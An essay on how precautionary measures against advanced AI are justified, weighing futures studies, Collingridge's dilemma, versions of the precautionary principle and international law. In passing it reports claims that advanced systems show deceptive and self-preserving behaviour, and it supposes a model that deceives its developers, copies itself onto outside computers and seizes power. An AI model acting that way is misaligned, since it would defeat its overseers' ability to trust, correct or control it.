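# How precautionary measures against the long-term risks of transformative technologies are justified

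## Futures studies, precaution and the transition to advanced AI

A precautionary measure is a step people take against a harm before it appears and before anyone can prove that it will. For example, a regulator may keep a new drug off the market until trials show it is safe, or a town may forbid building on land that might flood. Some researchers, officials and campaigners now call for such measures against *transformative artificial intelligence (AI)*, meaning AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They fear that some of the damage would be irreparable by the time anyone could measure it. Opponents answer that nobody has yet seen the harm, and that holding back a useful technology also does harm.

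The dispute draws on futures studies, whose practitioners describe what may happen, and on precautionary reasoning, which concerns when a feared future justifies acting now. Even a good description of a possible future is not enough to decide whether to act.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Futures studies is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, using scenarios, forecasts and expert panels. The Voroscope's *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) cites the futurists Roy Amara (1974) and Wendell Bell (1997) for this three-part division. In a town on a low coast, for example, the sea could submerge the harbour within a century, and the beach will probably narrow if present trends hold. The preferable future may be one in which the townspeople have moved uphill, but this expresses what they want rather than an estimate of what will happen. Futurists often draw these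 classes as a cone that opens out from the present, and some now count seven or eight classes.

Advocates of precaution often ask people to make sacrifices to avoid a future that is merely possible. An important question is therefore how probable a future must be before this request is fair.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, preferably with a date and a probability, and events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a story of how some future could come about, and its writer need not expect it to. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues sort the field's products by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They use "scenario" for all three. Aalto University's teaching pages pair the first question with forecasts from trends and historical data, the second with stories built from present drivers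 and uncertainties, and the third with working backwards from a desired end.

Scenarios are the typical product of futures studies. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) justifies them on the grounds that the future is uncertain, so people must prepare for several plausible futures and not just the one they expect.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US military, described the future in stories, as if people living in it had written them, and adopted the word "scenarios" for them. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, where he applied the method to social forecasting and public policy. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, one of his most controversial uses of it was to suggest that a country could win a nuclear war. Scenarios like Kahn's can make people think through events they would rather ignore,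 but even a detailed story about one side winning a nuclear war, or about machines taking over, is not evidence that this would happen.

Forecasting does not obviously do better with AI. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed the available methods, from novels to expert polls, and found none that reliably predicts the future of AI. He thinks specialists' books on AI tend to be well argued but poor at prediction, partly because each author writes from the perspective of one discipline and partly because trends break, or feed back on themselves in ways nobody has noticed. Surveys show what experts believe but not why, and all the respondents could be wrong in the same way. He claims only that scenarios and role-playing exercises widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer surprise them. He also warns of "the half pipe of doom", the biologist Drew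 Endy's name for the tendency to focus only on utopia or catastrophe. Critics of speculative scenarios take this complaint a good deal further.

### Prevention, precaution and kinds of uncertainty

A *prophylactic measure* is any step taken to prevent a harm, such as a traveller's vaccination. Prevention and precaution are both prophylactic, but they differ in what the person acting knows about the danger. If a laboratory has found cholera in a village well, a household that boils the water is practising *prevention*, because it is acting against a known danger. If nobody has tested the well but two neighbours have fallen ill, a household that boils its water is practising *precaution*, because the existence or size of the danger is still uncertain. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules under which such uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm.

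The right choice in this example seems obvious because boiling water takes little effort. If the family had to walk a day to another well instead, it would want to know more about the neighbours.

"Uncertain" covers several conditions that call for different responses. People face *risk*, in the strict sense, when they know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A motor insurer is roughly in this position, since it can estimate from the records of many thousands of drivers how many are likely to crash next year. People face *deep uncertainty* when they cannot assign probabilities that informed people would accept. A student choosing an occupation for the next forty years can imagine it thriving, shrinking or vanishing, but no careers adviser can give probabilities for these outcomes that other advisers would accept. *Ignorance* is deeper still, because people have not even thought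 of the outcome that matters. A family buying a refrigerator in 1950 could have worried about its price or wiring, but not about its coolant thinning the ozone layer, because chemists had not yet thought of that possibility.

A scenario can turn some ignorance into deep uncertainty, since it puts an outcome on the list. It cannot turn deep uncertainty into risk.

Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether the problem is one of risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Someone who treats the chance of disaster as a risk will want to multiply its probability by the size of the loss. Someone who trusts no probability estimate here needs another decision rule, and someone who emphasizes ignorance will probably care most about being able to change course.

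### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument against waiting until more is known comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

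*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why a technology can be hard to control by the time its effects are known. The effects become evident only when firms have built the technology into products, sold them at scale and let people arrange their lives around them. But the same process creates owners, workers and customers who want the technology to continue. People started to clean up cars, for example, only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. The article also argues that uncertainty is rarely neutral, because somebody profits from how it is resolved. It draws on work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about natural resources such as fisheries. When nobody is sure how large a catch a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so the fleet tends to take too much.

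Regulators have often coped with new technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make all control of technology futile. They managed because the harm came in familiar forms. For example, a new and poorly understood factory process may still emit familiar, well-understood smoke. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the strongest case of his dilemma, has done far less damage than many people expected. The law review article attributes roughly 35 deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer, to the accident. It estimates that coal-fired electricity in the United States caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

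The nuclear record is an example of early action that seems to have worked, so it doesn't support waiting. Engineers built several layers of safety into reactors, procedures and training because almost everyone recognised the need. Where regulators did catch up late, as with pollution, they succeeded only because natural systems were resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. Advanced AI appears to fit two descriptions on the article's list of hard cases: technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities, and dangers that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an innovation.

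Collingridge proposed several ways around the dilemma and did not conclude that societies should stop new technologies early. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect the rest of his work, including these proposals. He recommended keeping more than one technical option open, building systems that tolerate error, making experts less dogmatic, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. For instance, a supply system made of many small plants leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few enormous ones. His cases do not show whether anyone can develop advanced AI in this correctable way.

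### How AI became a subject of the field

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay on these worries, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). It covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He argued that these differed from earlier dangers because their products might copy themselves and spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that small groups could make such products, since this would take knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants. Joy thought defensive shields would come too late or be as dangerous as the thing they guarded against. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

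He had a precedent in the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other states. But he saw that governments had run the weapons programmes, while private companies were developing the new technologies for sale, so inspectors would have to examine commercial secrets on a scale that nobody had tried.

Joy had little evidence about the size of the danger. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither figure can rest on a count of past cases, since there are none. Joy's own predictions have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", devices that would build almost any product from its molecules up, was quite likely within 20 years, but it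 has not come. He also expected computing power to reach the human level in about 30 years, and that date no longer looks far-fetched. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Research on such dangers has since become its own field. Its central concept is *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Avin's survey is part of this literature. In the worst case he describes, which is typical of the field, people create a superintelligent system but fail to align it with humanity's interests, and this starts a relentless optimisation that leaves the planet uninhabitable for humans.

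Professional futurists have concentrated on how to govern the transition to advanced AI. The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation under Jerome Glenn, consulted 55 AI experts about the transition to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (The Millennium Project, 2023), which announced the first results, warned that advanced systems could arrive sooner than expected. According to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025), the whole project consisted of 22 questions to the experts, followed by an assessment of 40 regulations and five models of governance.

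Glenn then chaired a panel for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned in its report that AGI could emerge within this decade. It asked for a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory and a system for certifying safe AGI, and it wanted the UN to consider a convention and an agency. The Millennium Project summarised the report in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

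Glenn's case for moving early resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that acting late may be futile rather than just difficult. In a January 2026 essay, Glenn (2026) argued that if AGI escapes human control, there may be no way to restore reliable oversight. He therefore wants national licensing and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. He does not expect competition to produce restraint, because each company may believe it is more responsible than its rivals and feel a duty to build AGI first, with the result that all of them cut corners. He likens today's narrow AI to a small child, AGI to a teenager, and superintelligence to an adult whom the parents no longer control. This comparison relies on a good upbringing carrying over from one stage to the next, which is one of the things in doubt for machines. The 55 experts' answers are good evidence that informed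 people are worried, but they do not settle how likely a loss of control is, and Avin's caution about surveys applies to that question.

### What an "AI-dominated world" means

The phrase means a world in which machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions, whether or not people still control them. Joy took his picture of this world from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

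Kaczynski described two ways in which such a world might go. People might hand decisions to machines one at a time, because the machines decide better, until the system is too complex for people to run and turning it off "would amount to suicide". This would happen without people deliberately giving up power or machines seizing it. Alternatively, a tiny elite might keep control and no longer need anyone else's labour. He thought even a kind elite would reduce everyone else to something like domestic animals.

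The difference affects which measures to choose. A reliable off switch would help against a machine that pursued its own goals. It would do little for a public that could no longer live without the machines, and it might strengthen the elite that controlled it.

Such a world does not exist in late 2026. The leading AI systems write software and carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, but people still set the goals and often have to step in, and experts disagree about whether any system counts as AGI. Glenn wrote in January that many of the most advanced systems already showed deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. He also reported the view of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in 2025 described a "San Francisco Consensus" that AGI could arrive within three to five years. Planning bodies have begun to treat the prospect as a practical matter. In October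 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* published a paper on AGI that covers autonomous AI research, and in April 2026 it published one on international governance. The catastrophe that Joy and Glenn feared has not happened. If they are right about its nature, proof will come too late to use, but acting now may mean giving up a great deal for nothing if they are wrong. The case for precaution must therefore justify acting before anyone has seen the harm.

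## What the precautionary principle says

People who want to act before anyone has seen a harm usually appeal to the precautionary principle. The history of asbestos helps explain why. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because scientists had not proved the connection. By the time they had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

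To apply the precautionary principle, a government needs to know how bad a feared harm must be to justify action, how much evidence there must be for it, and what action to take. The common summary, "better safe than sorry", specifies none of these, and versions of the principle differ on all three. A version that would justify testing advanced AI may be far too weak to justify stopping it.

### The Rio and Wingspread statements

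Governments adopted the best-known version of the principle in 1992, at a United Nations conference on the environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to follow this approach "according to their capabilities", so poor countries have to do less than rich ones.

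In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at the Wingspread conference and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. They declared that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established some of the cause-and-effect relationships. They also put the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply evidence, on whoever proposes the activity. They said the decision process must be open and democratic, include anyone the activity might affect, and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

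Suppose a factory wants to use a new dye that killed fish in one laboratory test and left them unharmed in two others. Under the Rio wording, the government cannot refuse to act just because the tests disagree. It can still refuse if it decides that losing some fish is not serious damage, or that the only suitable filter costs too much. Under the Wingspread wording, which does not mention cost, the government should act on any threat of harm, and the factory has to show that the dye is safe.

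So the Wingspread statement goes further than the Rio text, because it calls for action rather than only removing one excuse for inaction. Both leave open how drastic the action should be. A government could follow the Wingspread statement by banning the dye, or perhaps just by monitoring the river.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all versions of the principle share a structure. Each has a *harm condition*, which sets how bad the feared outcome must be, and a *knowledge condition*, which sets how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it. Each also has a *remedy* to apply if the activity meets both conditions. The economist Alan Randall turned this into a formula with three blanks, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: if the evidence for a threat passes some level E, and the threat is graver than some level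 T, people should use a remedy stronger than some level R.

The principle's effect depends on how people specify it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, described a very strong version in which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), gives two more versions, one much stricter than the other.

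| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No delay of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects still unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
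| Sunstein's strong version | Any risk to health, safety or the environment | Bare possibility | Regulation, even at high cost |
| Steel's strict example | Irreversible harm | Bare possibility | A ban |
| Steel's milder example | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | A substitute, if feasible |

Philosophers call a version of the precautionary principle *weak* if it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and *strong* if it requires precautions against any serious and scientifically plausible hazard. A version is stronger if smaller harms or weaker evidence are enough to trigger it, or if it requires stricter precautions.

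The principle could apply, for example, to a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI systems of its day. A weak version might be that uncertainty about whether people could lose control of such a model is no reason to delay inexpensive tests, and few people would object to that. A strong version might forbid training a frontier model if people could conceivably lose control of it, which would close down much of the AI industry.

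### A dilemma for advocates of restriction

The philosopher Steve Clarke argued that no version of the principle does what opponents of new technologies want. Clarke (2005), in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, discussed proposals to halt or restrict research in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. Joy had called for limits on much the same fields five years earlier. The argument runs roughly as follows:

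1. The catastrophes in question are merely possible, so a version of the principle can justify severe restrictions only if it lets slight evidence trigger a severe remedy.
2. There is also slight evidence that severe restrictions could lead to catastrophe.
3. Such a version therefore supports the restrictions and also counts against them.
4. Weaker versions avoid this contradiction, but they are too weak to support restrictions on future technologies.

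Clarke, drawing on Sunstein and Manson, claimed that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. In a later chapter, *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, he added that weak versions may suit regulators but hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected gains and losses of each option. If he is right, someone who wants to stop AI research gains nothing by appealing to precaution.

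To test the charge against strong versions of the principle, suppose a government forbids anything that might lead to an irreversible catastrophe. An official applies this rule to a company's plan to train a new frontier model. The model might learn to deceive its developers, copy itself onto outside computers and eventually take power from people. Nobody can show that this is impossible, so the official forbids the training.

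A colleague applies the same rule to the ban. If law-abiding companies stop, a less careful government might build a similar system in secret. A state that tried to enforce the ban abroad might bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war. The ban might also delay a vaccine, designed with the help of AI, that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. These outcomes may all be unlikely, but the rule requires only that they be possible, so the government may neither allow the training nor forbid it.

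Several philosophers have proposed repairing the principle with a *de minimis* condition, a fixed minimum of evidence that a danger must reach before the principle applies. This would exclude the most far-fetched dangers. But as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution reach the same minimum. This could easily happen with AI, since both sides rely on similar arguments about competition. Anyone who agrees with Glenn that companies in a race will cut corners on safety has much the same reason to expect states in a race to cheat on a ban.

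The philosopher Per Sandin offers another defence. He holds that a measure is precautionary only with respect to the danger people have in mind. On his view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though the antibiotics might spread resistant bacteria. Steel replies that hospitals deciding on a general practice have no good reason to ignore resistance. By the same reasoning, supporters of a ban on training cannot set aside the risk of war by saying that the ban is a precaution against AI.

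Some defenders appeal to the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel says this doesn't help a regulator, because regulating is also an action. If a government banned a company's model, it would be causing any harm that came from the ban, whereas if it allowed the model, it would only be failing to prevent the harm that came from it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a better reply, that the charge of paralysis depends on two questionable assumptions. One is that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, although most versions mention only severe dangers. The other is that acting and not acting are usually about equally dangerous, but studies of past regulatory failures suggest otherwise. It is hard to see, for instance, how an early restriction on asbestos could have done as much harm as the dust. The reply is less convincing for AI,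 because critics of a ban can describe catastrophes that a ban could lead to.

### Whether weak versions are trivial

The charge that weak versions of the principle achieve nothing is easier to answer. The essay *Precautions & nature* says that "no reasonable person could object" to weak versions such as the Rio text. Sunstein thinks they have no force because everyone already complies with them.

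Some people still argue for delay on grounds of uncertainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wants regulators to postpone any rules aimed at an existential threat from AI until they have "greater knowledge". If a principle like Rio's applied to AI, and if the threat were serious, he could not use lack of knowledge to justify the delay. He would need his other argument, that regulation would get in the way of "extraordinary benefits". The Rio wording still allows this argument, since it covers only cost-effective measures.

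Opponents of regulation can also deny that there is a threat. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". The governor vetoed the bill. A weak version of the precautionary principle doesn't answer the Chamber's complaint, because it applies only once people agree that there is a threat worth considering.

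Weak versions therefore rule out one bad argument that opponents of regulation have used. Clarke still seems right that someone who wants to halt AI research needs a stronger version.

### Consistency and efficiency

Steel tries to escape the dilemma by restricting how people may fill in Manson's blanks. He starts with what he calls the *meta-precautionary principle*, which forbids treating uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious environmental threat. Officials can use it to reject any decision method that would leave them waiting for certainty, but not to decide whether drinking water may contain 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion of arsenic.

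He then requires *proportionality*, meaning that a precaution's severity should match the plausibility and seriousness of the threat. Earlier writers had said this too, but in terms he found too vague to answer the charge of contradiction. He divides it into two tests:

- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that people use to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution.
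- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

One of his examples is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which its supporters defended as a precaution against weapons that Iraq might have had. If slight evidence of a terrible outcome were enough to justify an invasion, it would also be enough to rule one out, because invasions can plausibly have terrible outcomes too. If every version of the principle that supports the war also rules it out, the principle cannot justify the war.

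To choose a version of the principle, a government first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence under which some precaution passes the consistency test.

Suppose the target is to avoid human extinction. If any conceivable danger counts, almost every measure fails, as the ban on training did. The government could instead count only dangers with a scientifically plausible mechanism. Suppose experiments in which AI systems deceive their testers provide such a mechanism for the danger from training. A ban enforced by air strikes would probably still fail, because strategists understand at least as well how air strikes could lead to nuclear war. A ban that states agreed to and verified through inspections might pass, and so might a licence that companies could get only after safety tests. If both would meet the target,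 the efficiency test favours whichever costs less, probably the licence. If licensing would not prevent extinction, the agreed ban is the remaining option.

This reply rescues the principle from contradiction, since people must discard any precaution that the same version also counts against. It also shows what is wrong with Clarke's argument. A version can consistently support a severe restriction if the evidence that the technology could cause a catastrophe is stronger than the evidence that the restriction could. The two sides disagree about whether this is true of AI, which is a question of fact that rewording the principle will not settle.

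The choice of target causes more trouble. If the only harm that counts is extinction, a ban could delay medicines and lead to millions of deaths without failing the consistency test. The efficiency test would not help, because it only compares precautions with one another and does not measure whether any of them is worth its drawbacks. If millions of early deaths also count, the same ban might fail. A government could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing a suitable target. The philosopher Christian Munthe praises Steel's book highly but thinks it lacks ethical foundations. This matters because applying the principle requires choosing a target.

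Philosophers also debate how the principle relates to decision theory. Some read it as *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Martin Peterson claims to have proved that every serious version of the principle is inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice.

### The problem of scope

Even a consistent version of the precautionary principle may fail to trigger when it should. Precautionary principles appeal to people partly because they seem to prevent procrastination about dangers that are hard to quantify. The philosopher Johanna Thoma questioned this in a talk, *Time for Caution* (2020), and an article of the same name (2022). Risks large and likely enough to trigger a precautionary principle typically build up over time, out of many small acts. For example, a single cigarette hardly changes anyone's chance of lung cancer, so a smoker who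 avoids only acts that carry a serious risk of cancer can always light the next one.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, applies the problem to AI. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the total danger, so no single decision triggers the principle. Even people who know the total is close to the threshold may carry on, because the threshold is probably vague and one more system does not seem to make a difference.

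Suppose a government forbids any activity with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers plan to release 100 models, and each release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, independently of the others. Each release then has a 0.999 chance of causing no catastrophe, so the chance that all 100 cause none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.905:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

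Each release has only a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a tenth of the 1 percent limit, but the whole series has about a 9.5 percent chance, more than nine times the limit. The total risk passes the limit at the eleventh release, although that release is no more dangerous than the first.

I chose these numbers only to illustrate the problem, and the result depends on the releases being independent. If the models shared a design, so that either all or none would cause a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe across the whole series could be as low as 0.1 percent. If each model were more capable than the one before, the later ones might each carry a risk much higher than 0.1 percent.

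When a government considers a single release, Vredenburgh thinks the principle probably requires it to go ahead, since the risk is tiny and the benefit significant. This seems slightly too strong, because if a release does not trigger the principle, other reasons have to decide the matter, although these will often favour release. When the government considers the whole series, the principle probably calls for caution. The two views lead to opposite decisions, so the government cannot look for an option that is right on both. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to determine how far ahead decision-makers look. Given how they have dealt with climate change, she doubts they will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI.

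### Decisive and accumulative risks

The problem of scope is especially clear for *accumulative* AI risks, which Vredenburgh, following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes from *decisive* ones. A decisive risk is the chance of a sudden, large event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Vredenburgh's example is nuclear war, because a few people have central control of the weapons and could start one deliberately. An accumulative risk grows as many AI systems spread through politics, business and the armed forces and gradually weaken them, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a catastrophe. Kaczynski's story of people handing decisions to machines one at a time describes a similar process.

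Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. This did no visible damage for a long time because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing prompted stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock could bring down many banks together. Similarly, an AI system in one company's accounts department seems harmless, and people see the danger only when they consider all such systems together.

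Sudden and accumulative risks call for different measures. A serious accident might frighten the public into supporting a ban on the kind of AI system that could cause a sudden disaster, much as accidents turned people against nuclear power. An accumulative risk may give no such warning, because a society can absorb shocks until it is close to collapse. Governments would therefore need to look for weaknesses before anything fails. Central banks do this with stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh says researchers still have to develop comparable tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

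She also objects on moral grounds to waiting for an accident. A regulator who kept safety rules lax in the hope that a disaster would build support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end. Even a regulator who intended no accident could not count on one severe enough to produce a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive.

### Judging policies instead of single acts

The natural reply to the problem of scope is that governments should apply the principle to policies rather than to single releases. A smoker should decide whether to smoke at all, not just whether to have the next cigarette. Likewise, a government should assess the policy of allowing every release that looks safe enough by itself. In the example above, this policy carries a 9.5 percent risk and clearly fails. To keep the total risk from 100 releases below 1 percent, the government would have to hold each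 one to about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the example's risk per release.

Defenders of the principle can add that other rules share this difficulty. Steel notes that any decision rule might give one answer about antibiotics for a single patient and another about antibiotics for all similar patients. But the difficulty is worse for a rule with a threshold than for most others. In a cost-benefit analysis, an official would count a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe against every release, whereas under a threshold rule the official would ignore it every time.

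Judging policies is a correct but incomplete reply, because somebody has to be in charge of the policy. Suppose ten companies release ten models each, and each company's series carries a risk of just under 1 percent. Every company can sincerely say that it is within the limit, but the combined risk is 9.5 percent. Only an authority over the whole industry could apply the limit to the total, and if the companies are in different countries, no single government has that authority.

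People can also draw the boundary too widely. If they counted all computer research as one activity, it would probably exceed any reasonable limit, and they would have to ban much harmless work. A sensible boundary would probably group acts that contribute to the same danger and that a single decision could control. The principle does not supply this boundary, as Vredenburgh observes, so people have to argue for one separately.

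### Whether international law already requires action

If the danger comes from many developers in many countries, states would have to act together. Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges them to regulate AI. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, because states apply it widely and have included it in many treaties, for example on climate change, the sea and biodiversity.
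2. It extends beyond the environment. For instance, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets states take provisional measures to protect health when the scientific evidence is insufficient.
3. AI meets the conditions for applying it, because many leading experts fear irreversible harm, and disagreement among scientists is no excuse for delay.
4. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, so states must regulate AI.

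The authors argue against waiting for proof by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador, who said during climate change negotiations in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They think the same could be true of AI.

The right to life is necessary to the argument for precaution because private companies develop much of the technology, and human rights law binds only states. A state must nevertheless protect people from threats that companies create, and it may be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. It added that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law also has the practical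 advantage that courts and committees already exist to hear complaints.

It is harder to show that states have a duty to take precautions. Some lawyers think the principle only permits states to regulate under uncertainty. That reading would help a government defend its AI rules in a trade dispute, but it would not oblige a reluctant government to make such rules. To support the stricter reading, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

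The main doubt is whether a principle that developed in environmental law applies to AI. The paper acknowledges contrary opinions in its notes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that general international law restricts the principle to the environment. In 2006 a WTO panel observed that no international court or tribunal had yet authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The 2011 opinion was about the seabed, and the Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only when discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

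Some rulings from the European Court of Human Rights aren't about protecting nature, but they don't extend the precautionary principle to the long-term risks of technology either. They include cases about a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. How such places can kill is already known, so these rulings are closer to prevention than to precaution. When someone threatens a particular person's life, the court has required a "real and immediate risk", and it is doubtful that human extinction from AI would meet this test.

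Druzin and colleagues answer that environmental law was always meant to protect human life, so its principles should cover other grave threats to life. This is a reasonable argument for extending the law, but it does not show that courts have already done so. Even a court that accepted it would probably leave states much choice. Druzin and colleagues describe a duty to keep assessing the danger and to have laws on licensing, supervision and safety, but they leave the form of regulation to later work. A state could probably fulfil this duty while its companies kept training frontier models.

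## When a scenario is too speculative to act on

Opponents of California's SB 1047 dismissed the dangers it was meant to prevent as speculative fiction. To answer them, supporters of precaution have to say how much evidence or argument a scenario needs before it can justify action. This minimum is the scenario's *plausibility threshold*. People disagree about where the threshold lies for AI and which scenarios reach it.

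People living below a dam can conceive of it crumbling to dust overnight, but their town would be foolish to spend money on this scenario, because nobody knows of a process that would cause it. If inspectors find muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam, as has happened before other dams gave way, a breach becomes plausible, because people know how the dam could fail and may have seen the start of it. A breach may still be improbable, since a leaking dam can hold for decades. The town can reasonably pay for more inspections without believing that a breach is likely, although it would want better evidence before moving everyone out.

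Much of the dispute over AI is about whether anyone has seen muddy water yet.

### The "if and then" objection

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann complained that writers on future technology often draw conclusions from a scenario without first showing that it is plausible. He was discussing nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings. A writer would begin with a harmless conditional, such as "if we could ever conquer ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder", and a few lines later would treat anyone who questioned the research as complicit in murder. The writer had given no reason to think the research would succeed, but the "if" had disappeared and readers felt they had to respond. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

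An argument about AI with the same fault might run as follows:

1. If people built a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals of its own, it could take control from them.
2. Losing control in this way would be a catastrophe that nobody could repair.
3. Governments must therefore act now to prevent it.

Both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow. The argument also needs some reason to think that people might build such a machine soon enough for action now to make a difference. Providing evidence for this would answer Nordmann's complaint.

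Writers often support a speculative scenario by extending a trend. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer about 2 bits of information a minute through a brain–computer interface, and four years later they could send 40, or roughly five letters. The draft minutes of one workshop projected that, at a similar rate of progress, such patients might communicate at nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that nobody had shown that spelling out words by concentration was a step towards transmitting thoughts. Patients had not reached that speed by 2020, but in 2023 research teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce more than 60 words a minute. The projection was still a weak argument, although the hope behind it was less absurd than it looked.

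Nordmann also attacked an early argument about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

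The comparison seems unfair because Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which takes far less evidence than asking them to restrict an industry. The possibility was also worth considering, since experts now argue about whether existing systems count as AGI. But Nordmann was right that being unable to rule out a possibility is not enough to justify acting on it. As Clarke's dilemma shows, the precaution itself might also cause a catastrophe.

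Nordmann also argues that people who live with a new technology will have different values, so judging it on their behalf is paternalistic. This argument has some force against Kaczynski's picture of humans living like contented domestic animals, because such people might not mind. But it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to hold different values.

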